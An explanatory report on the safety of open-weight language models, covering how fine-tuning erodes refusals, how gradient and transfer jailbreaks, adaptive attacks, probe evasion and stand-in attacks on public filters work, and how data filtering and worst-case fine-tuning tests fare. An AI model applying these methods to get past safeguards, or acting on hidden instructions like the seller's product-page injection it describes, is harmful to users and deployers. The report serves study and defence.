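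People also average a chat model's weights with those of its base version to make its stated confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that this lowered scores on a test of toxic language towards those of the base model, while knowledge related to weapons stayed about the same. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't address the risk to customers of a company that deploys the merged model and assumes it is as safe as the chat version.

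Safety-aware merging tries to keep the useful changes and leave out the harmful ones. *SafeMERGE* (2025) blends in weights from a safe model only in selected layers. It restored the medical model's refusals to 72.0% in Seth and colleagues' tests. It worked consistently when it combined the weights by simple averaging, but a more elaborate technique called TIES sometimes made the model more harmful.

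### Who is able to retest

Most of these remedies are available only to the person making the change. Mixing in safety examples and constraining the training require control of the fine-tuning. A patch requires the finished weights and matching reference models. Someone who downloads a quantized merge of two fine-tuned models may have none of these, and may not know what the original model was. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for a fault.

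A company that offers hosted fine-tuning runs every job on its own servers, so it can add safety examples to each customer's data without being asked, test the resulting model, and refuse to deploy it if it fails. If the company quantizes a model to save money, it can run the same tests and go back to the unquantized version if the quantized one fails. Hosting doesn't preserve safety unless the company takes these steps. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5's refusals weakened even though all the fine-tuning took place on OpenAI's servers.

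The developer of an open-weight model can't test every variant, because it doesn't know what most of them are. Four small base models in Han and Takahashi's survey had about 2,700 labelled descendants on Hugging Face, and companies keep others private. Merging and quantization can also multiply the number of variants. Merging ten fine-tuned models in pairs would create 45 more, and offering all 55 in eight quantized formats would produce 440 versions to test.

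The original developer can make testing easier for others by publishing its safety tests, a small set of refusal examples, and quantized versions it has already tested. Qi and colleagues suggest that the open-source community build training software that mixes in safety examples by default, which would protect people who never think about the problem. They also suggest that licences could require a safety test before anyone releases a fine-tuned version.

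Seth and colleagues argue that the downstream developer who fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage to its safety. That developer knows what the model is for and can write the fair-lending questions that a general test leaves out. People who inherit a model without its training history are in a weaker position. Seth and colleagues based their advice on damage they had caused themselves under controlled conditions, and it is still unknown whether the same repairs work on a model someone else fine-tuned.

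## What access to the weights adds to jailbreak attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a safeguard without changing the model's weights. Tampering does change the weights, so it works only on a copy the attacker controls, while a jailbreak can also work on someone else's copy, including one behind an API. Access to the weights makes some jailbreaks much easier to find. This mainly helps people attack someone else's system when it resembles a model they can download, because anyone running a downloaded model can remove its refusals instead.

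### How a gradient guides the search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker can read the weights and internal activity and compute gradients. Attackers at the other two levels can only send requests and see the answers, either with the model's probabilities or as text alone.

A model turns each token of a request into a list of numbers before processing it. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of those numbers. Each slope gives the effect of a slight increase in that number on the chance of a particular answer. If x stands for the input numbers, h for the harmful answer the attacker wants and g for the gradient, then for a small change Δ:

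log P(h | x + Δ) ≈ log P(h | x) + g · Δ

Suppose the input had only two numbers and g were (3, −1). Raising the first number by 0.1 would make the answer about 35% more likely, and raising the second by 0.1 would make it about 10% less likely. A white-box attacker gets both estimates from one calculation. A query-only attacker has to try each change separately, and a real input has many thousands of numbers. Even with two, if the model refuses after both changes, the attacker can't tell from the text alone which one came closer.

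Gradient estimates are accurate only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. This is one reason Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that revise the text directly. Someone who runs the model can avoid this problem by feeding it numbers that don't correspond to any word, which a text API doesn't allow. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack of this kind by Schwinn and Geisler on Circuit Breakers, the defence that introduced Representation Rerouting. The attack succeeded every time on both models the defence's developers had released.

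### Transfer from open models to closed ones

Jailbreaks used to take a lot of human ingenuity. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to automate the search for a suffix, a string of text that a user adds to the end of a request. They tested each suffix on 100 harmful requests that they had not used to find it. One suffix worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, an open model, and another worked on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best earlier automated method also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2.

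More surprisingly, suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones. The table shows how often five closed models complied with 388 harmful requests. In the last column, an attack counts as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

| Closed model | Request alone | With one suffix | With several to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
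| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5. The attack almost always failed on Claude 2, so even in 2023 an attack was far from certain to transfer to another model.

Later gradient methods have improved on these attacks, but transfer is still unreliable. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix found on Vicuna, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, all of which are now old. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 46 models and used a single open Qwen model to build its transfer attacks. These succeeded least often on Claude and GPT models, more often on Gemini, and most often on several families of open models.

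Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent jailbreaks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports a new class of attack that used only queries to defeat safeguards two AI companies had deployed. Both companies reproduced the attack and began work on mitigations.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known jailbreaks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

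Attacks did not need access to the weights to succeed. One defence adds a protective instruction to every conversation. A gradient attack, which requires the weights, beat it 96% of the time, and a method that learned from the results of earlier attempts beat it 98% of the time. The same study included a contest with more than 500 human participants. Together, they broke every system in a selected set of defended systems, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

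When a defence reads a model's internal activity, white-box access lets an attacker see exactly what it measures. *Revisiting JBShield* cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who used gradients to find inputs that produced harmful answers while keeping the internal activity indistinguishable from that of a harmless request. This makes it harder to protect an open model with a probe like Anthropic's, because an attacker could test attacks against a published probe. People attacking Claude can't compute its internal activity, so they have to guess what Anthropic's probe detects.

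### When tampering is easier

Someone who has the weights seems to have little use for a jailbreak. Removing the refusal direction takes little effort and works on most later requests, while a jailbreak may fail on the next question. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that making an open model harder to jailbreak may not improve security, because an attacker can easily remove its safety training instead.

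This objection is largely right about private copies. Resistance to jailbreaks still helps when users have never heard of altered models or can't change the weights, as with a school's homework assistant. But the objection assumes that the attacker wants only a harmful answer, which any unrestricted copy can supply.

Some attackers want to affect a particular system. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a seller who uses prompt injection, hiding instructions on a product page so that AI agents that shop for people choose a more expensive product. Removing the refusals from a private copy of the model would not affect the shopper's agent, but the seller can use the copy to work out which hidden instructions are likely to succeed. The same applies to attacks on an assistant that can read a company's files or send email, since the downloaded model has neither the files nor the email account.

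### Products built on a public model

Many companies fine-tune an open model on their own data and keep the result private. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could jailbreak such a private model using only the public model it was built from. The researchers fine-tuned eight open chat models for five tasks each, then attacked the fine-tuned models without sending them any trial queries. The table gives the average success rate against fine-tuned versions of four of the eight models.

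| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in other languages, no use of the public model | 17.4% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 14.2% |
| Zou and colleagues' method, on the public model | 24.4% | 12.4% | 30.0% | 24.4% |
| Zou and colleagues' method, on the product's own weights | 47.4% | 34.8% | 59.0% | 65.0% |
| Tan and colleagues' method, on the public model | 69.6% | 75.8% | 86.2% | 67.2% |

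With the 2023 method, the attacker's success rate was about half to two-thirds lower when they had only the public model. Tan and colleagues more than recovered this loss by training a simple classifier on the public model's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would carry over. This worked because fine-tuning changes much of a model's internal activity only slightly.

Quantizing or watermarking the products made little difference. Further training on human preferences helped somewhat, cutting the attack's success rate on one Llama 2 product from 69% to 62%. These are small models without the filters a careful company would add, so attacks would probably succeed less often against a well-defended service. But keeping fine-tuned weights secret protects a company less than it might expect if attackers know which public model it started from. One weakness in a popular model can also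 affect many products from unrelated companies.

### Closed models with a public lookalike

A closed model has no public parent, but an open model may still resemble it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To measure how alike two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which other prompts each model placed closest to each one in its internal activity:

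similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model)

No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, and a jailbreak's strong success on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee that jailbreaks won't transfer.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one case this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better on the original. An attacker might be able to imitate a closed model this way without sending it a suspicious request, so monitoring for harmful questions could miss the preparation. But the team tested only open models as targets, and the low transfer rates to Claude and GPT suggest that a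 good imitation of a leading closed model is harder to make.

### Filter models whose weights are public

Practising on a downloaded filter before attacking the real service can be very effective. *Claudini* (2026) found that AI agents could design new white-box attacks that got up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons past OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The best existing method got under 50% past it. An attacker who gets past the filter still needs the model behind it to answer.

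In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a system in which filters checked both the requests to a Qwen model and its answers. An ordinary jailbreak method never succeeded on their set of especially dangerous requests. An attack tailored to each part of the system, using queries alone, succeeded on 71% of them. The team also developed attacks on the filters of a stand-in system built from a different open model, and these succeeded on 33% of the requests when transferred to the real target.

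The stand-in attack took 15 hours on a data-centre chip and the query-only attack took 507, so at $3 an hour they would cost $45 and about $1,500. The stand-in attack would also have exposed the attacker to much less monitoring, since it needed only about 40 attempts per request on the real system. However, McKenzie and colleagues say it would fail against a filter that checks an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's does.

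They advise companies not to publish the filters they rely on, or closely related ones. This advice conflicts with the case for giving small developers good filters for free. A large company can do both by publishing one filter and protecting its own service with another trained on private data, but a small developer may have only the public one.

Keeping a filter's weights secret also gives only limited protection. Nasr and colleagues got past Google's Model Armor, a proprietary filter, more than 90% of the time, about as often as they got past two filters with public weights. But their attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a service can withhold. A service can also make every refusal look the same, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend, so that an attacker can't tell which part of the system blocked the request.

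### What defenders gain from the same access

A developer can already run white-box tests on its own model. Publishing the weights lets outsiders run them too, and they may look for problems the developer missed or would rather not publicize. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's release allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Zingg and colleagues add that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models came from open models and then proved useful for closed ones. Zou and colleagues, for example, shared their early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

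Gradients also help defenders train more robust models. Nasr and colleagues note that training on a fixed list of attacks fails quickly once attackers adapt. In image recognition, the only kind of adversarial training that gave meaningful robustness generated new attacks throughout training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it included. Tan and colleagues used the signals behind their own attack to build a defence for fine-tuned products, and report that it reduced attack transfer without making the products less useful. *Claudini* argues that automated attacks like its own should be the minimum test for any new defence.

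Zingg and colleagues nevertheless think that access to the weights currently favours attackers. Finding a weakness mostly requires enough computing power, but fixing one reliably may require retraining the model, and an attacker can keep using the old version. This argument is strong when the attacker runs the model, but weaker when a company hosts it and can update its filters or replace the model.

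## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering, which removes selected material from a model's training data, has withstood fine-tuning better than any other safeguard a developer can build into the weights. The strongest results come from biology experiments with small models. Hacking knowledge seems much harder to filter out. When Moonshot tried to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the model still solved 81.0% of the tasks on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering.

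### Declining to answer and not knowing

If a model learned how to grow a dangerous virus and was later trained to refuse to explain it, an attacker only has to get it to answer, but the attacker would have to teach the method to a model that never encountered it in training.

Unlearning mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model. Since training on unrelated text can bring this knowledge back, the *Deep Ignorance* team also fine-tuned its models on Wikipedia articles. This quickly disabled Circuit Breakers, a defence that developers add after the main training run, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

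### How a filter sorts the training text

Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to sort them, and even a small error rate affects many documents. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, it removes 950 dangerous ones and 49,950 harmless ones, and misses 50 dangerous ones. A stricter filter would catch more of those 50 but also remove more harmless documents.

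*Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, describes a two-stage filter. The researchers had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then searched every training document for those terms, which takes little compute, and kept any document with fewer than two of them. The rest could go to a classifier trained on 198,184 documents to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology and general text. The program discarded documents if the classifier's estimate of the probability that they were threat-related was above a threshold.

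The team tried two filters. The strong filter discarded every document the keyword search flagged. The weak filter did the same for the main phase of training, but used the classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless for a shorter last phase, which contained more instructional and specialist text.

| Out of every million documents | Main phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the keyword search | 915,800 | 906,400 |
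| Removed by the strong filter | 84,200 | 93,600 |
| Removed by the weak filter | 84,200 | 49,600 |

In the last phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents for use in training. Running it took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips, which a company that can pay to train a large model can afford.

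Filtering mistakes cost more than the filtering itself. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to retrain the model from scratch. They also list the many languages of internet text as a difficulty. An English keyword list would miss much of the same information in Russian or Chinese.

### What the filtered models knew

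Each model in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team measured dangerous knowledge with the multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version that leaves the list of choices out of the prompt and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

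The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though Circuit Breakers lowered scores further. The team saw no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology, but warns that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens from the documents that had produced the keyword list. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. Another attack, which directly alters the model's internal activity, worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the model wasn't shown the choices. The researchers therefore suspect that it made the model better at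 guessing and did not uncover any knowledge.

The researchers expect good training text to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing time, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. Collecting text would probably cost less, since that figure includes writing the test questions and covers chemical weapons and hacking as well as biology. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in, and truly dangerous material could be harder to obtain. Little is known about how good an attacker's text needs to be.

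The team also tried teaching the models false biology. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related documents, once with subtle errors and once with obvious ones, and mixed these versions into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

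These models were small and could not hold a conversation, and the unfiltered one scored just over 50% on the WMDP biology questions. A larger model may learn more from each document, so the few that get past the filter could be enough to teach it the dangerous material. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. They generally favour filtering, but their view is not independent evidence, because Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*.

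### Whole fields, narrow topics and attitudes

Filtering has also failed. A 2025 paper by Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite this result and conclude that filtering can work but may depend on how a developer does it. Developers report few details, so it is hard to say what went wrong in gpt-oss. OpenAI's filter may have been too loose, or a much more capable model may have pieced together what the filter removed. The next section covers OpenAI's own attempts to fine-tune gpt-oss for harm.

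Casper and colleagues report good results from filtering out whole scientific fields, but these results have not extended to narrower scientific topics. One possible reason is that a narrow filter leaves all the neighbouring material in place, so the model needs to learn little more to acquire what was removed.

Filtering has worked least well against attitudes such as toxicity. Two groups trained models on text without toxic or otherwise harmful content, then gave them safety training. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen the harmful text. The paper's own tests of some of these models found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either.

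The two groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. The *Deep Ignorance* team accepts this for attitudes but not for technical knowledge. A model can write an insult with words learned from ordinary text, so removing insults from the training data doesn't remove the ability. A laboratory method depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily work them out. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. It also implies that filtering can't replace refusal training, because willingness to follow a harmful instruction is an attitude too.

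### Finer filters and active suppression

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead. A long article on the history of medicine could lose a passage on weapons and keep the rest. The paper reports that, for the same reduction in the unwanted ability, token filtering harms other abilities less than document filtering does. The method also withstood adversarial fine-tuning and worked with imperfectly labelled examples.

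Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is some reassurance for developers who worry that large models will learn from whatever a filter misses. But the classifier flags tokens *about* a dangerous subject, which are not always the ones that improve a dangerous skill. The paper therefore calls filtering a blunt instrument and advises against using it as the only safeguard. In its experiments, filtering and refusal training seemed to strengthen each other.

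*DETER*, the method that suppresses medical knowledge during the main training run, alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the unwanted text less likely. If θ stands for the weights and L for the model's prediction error, the two kinds of step are:

learn the filtered text: θ ← θ − η × (slope of L on filtered text)

suppress the unwanted text: θ ← θ + μ × (slope of L on unwanted text)

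Here η and μ are small numbers that set the size of each step. The researchers tested how much medical text a model with a billion weights needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. After suppression, it needed over 20 times as much as after filtering alone. This could matter a good deal where dangerous text is scarce, because an attacker can rent more chips more easily than they can find more documents. The ratio may differ for a subject related to weapons.

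Developers also filter the training data of models that process DNA or proteins. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, and ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins. In 2025 Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't show how much the filter had achieved, because nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. The study therefore trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering to measure how much computing it takes to recover what each one lost. People trying to reverse the filtering may find the data they need more easily than they would find dangerous written instructions,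 since public databases hold many viral genomes.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot has published an unusually direct comparison for a leading open-weight model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the company noticed that its model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model. It traced the improvement to two sources, and removed security-related material from both while keeping general coding tasks:

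- **Mid-training**, a stage between the main training run and the final training, used general text that happened to include material on security.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score, included some security tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The scores below come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

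| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. However, an attacker isn't limited to three attempts. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, six attempts would raise the released model's score to about 96%. The real figure would be lower, because the model may fail the harder tasks every time.

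Most of the improvement therefore came from training that Moonshot kept, which fits the overlap between the skills of attacking and defending software. The timing of the removal may also have limited its effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training. If K3's main training run included ordinary text about security, K3.1 Pro would have inherited what K3 learned from it. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, trained on filtered text from the start. K3.1 Pro is thus a test of late filtering on a difficult subject and doesn't show how well earlier filtering would have worked.

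Moonshot told AsiaOne that it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. It compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months, and said its model was still behind them. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also put K3.1 Pro slightly below DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten. The removal met Moonshot's standard, but that standard rises as other companies release better models, so it would allow Moonshot to publish models with stronger hacking abilities every few months.

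### What outsiders have tested since the release

Nobody else can rerun Moonshot's hacking test because Moonshot has not published it. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that in government tests K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable US models got to step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall in the same assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. A similar assessment of K3.1 Pro would show whether the large rise on Moonshot's own test carries over to other tests, but none seems to have appeared in the month after the weights came out on 4 November.

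The only outside test published that month measured refusals. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model helped with 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% with a simple jailbreak. The refusals are weak, so the risk depends a good deal on what the model can do once it complies. The test doesn't show whether fine-tuning can restore the hacking skill that Moonshot removed.

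There are reasons to expect that it can. The gap is only 9.5 points, and the model already has most of the skills involved. Security researchers also publish a lot about the flaws they find, so training material is much easier to find than for biological weapons. Unlike a laboratory experiment, an attack on a program can be checked automatically, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning.

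The main obstacle is the size of the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion weights. Suppose an attacker fine-tuned all of them on 300 million tokens, about as many as in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks. At six operations per weight and token, and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip:

6 × (2.8 × 10¹²) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ operations ≈ 3,500 chip-hours

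At $3 an hour, that comes to about $10,500. The true cost could be lower, because K3 uses only some of its weights for each token. But reinforcement learning would raise it, because the model has to attempt every task many times. A criminal group could pay for this, but it might not bother, since the unaltered model already solves four tasks out of five.

### Information supplied from outside the model

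A filtered model can still use the missing facts if a user pastes a scientific paper into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version the model saw only the question, and in the "open-book" version it also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

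Adding Circuit Breakers to filtered models often kept them from answering even when the abstract contained the answer, so each defence covered a weakness of the other. But no combination stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

The researchers doubt that retrieval makes a filtered model very dangerous, since a person who can search for the information could read it without the model's help. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on dozens of papers a beginner can't understand. The open-book test doesn't settle the matter, because they asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial after reading the abstract. Doing well on them shows that a model can find an answer in a short passage, but not that it could plan an experiment or notice a mistake in one. Those tasks might require the background knowledge that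 the filter removed.

Newer models can take in far more than an abstract. K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, or about ten books. Someone who has downloaded a model can attach any collection of documents, so filtering protects an open model best when the dangerous information is hard to find anywhere, including on the web.

### Knowledge that defenders need

The same knowledge often has good uses. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses spread, and security teams need to know how attackers break into software. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argued that open models can help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The removal presumably also made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at this work, and a security team can't ask Moonshot to restore the missing skill in its downloaded copy.

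*Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company hosting a model could filter sensitive biology out of the model's training data and keep it in a separate database, from which the model could retrieve information only when working for a trusted user. Something similar could work for an open model if the developer published the weights but kept the database on its own server. The database would then be a hosted safeguard, and it would protect only information that people couldn't easily get elsewhere.

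Filtering also requires someone to decide what counts as dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* avoided the question by using an existing test to define its target. *Position* (2026), which describes alignment methods as a censor's toolkit, warns that a government or company could use the same filters to suppress information it dislikes. Keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and language-model filters can remove whole viewpoints. Filtering a public dataset can also affect the models of other developers who train on it without knowing it was filtered.

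Outsiders could check for this more easily if developers published their filters and the text they removed. But when that text is dangerous, publishing it would give attackers a ready-made training set. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models and filtering code but withheld the documents the filter removed.

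## Testing a model as others could modify it

A developer that hosts a model can test it with its filters and refusals in place, because everyone will use it under those conditions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals and train it further, so its developer also needs to know what a modified version could do. A worst-case evaluation tries to find out by having skilled people make the model as dangerous as they can. OpenAI published one for gpt-oss in August 2025. Outside tests of the leading open models in 2026 mostly measured the models as released and focused on hacking.

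Developers of open models have usually reported how often a model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that this describes only the version the developer released. In the paper's tests, gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%.

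### How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They modified a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and kept the modified copies private.

They first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser while working on problems from public and internal datasets. It also practised finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where it trailed human experts most. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag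 challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

For comparison, the team tested three open models in biology (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3 in both fields. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker could already get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

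| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four in-house tests, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

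SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

The study also clarifies why filtering seemed to do so little for gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut this way, and found no difference in biology. But a model can still learn a subject from half of the text about it, so the result is little evidence of how well more thorough filtering works, such as the kind *Deep Ignorance* tested.

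The hacking version improved so little partly because the original never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

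### How the results affected the release

Before the release, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

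The second question concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. In effect, the study estimated it as a difference:

measured margin = (score of gpt-oss after harmful training) − (best score of a rival open model as released)

If OpenAI missed the most effective way of training gpt-oss for harm, the first score is too low and the margin looks too small. But OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rivals, so the second score is also too low, which makes the margin look too large. Nobody knows which error is bigger. The comparison is most convincing where an unmodified rival did as well as the altered gpt-oss.

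Even an accurate margin can mislead if developers keep repeating the argument. If each new open model scored 3 points above the last, no single release would look important, but ten releases would add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Their caution was justified for hacking. In 2025, they judged every model they had evaluated to be well below "High", but about a year later GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks.

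Two leading Chinese developers published a different kind of evidence in 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests and had vetted security partners evaluate the model for two weeks before releasing the weights. Moonshot published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security-related training data. These results help outsiders judge what the models can do, but they don't measure how much more dangerous further training could make them. The gpt-oss study measured this and is still an unusually thorough example of such a test by a developer.

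### Government tests of GLM and Kimi

In the United States, CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as mixed. GLM-5.2 helped develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but it appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open models. CAISI says these tests measured only resistance to prompts.

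The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing V8, and full credit for running code of its own choice. According to UK AISI and CAISI, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never earned full credit on a flaw, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

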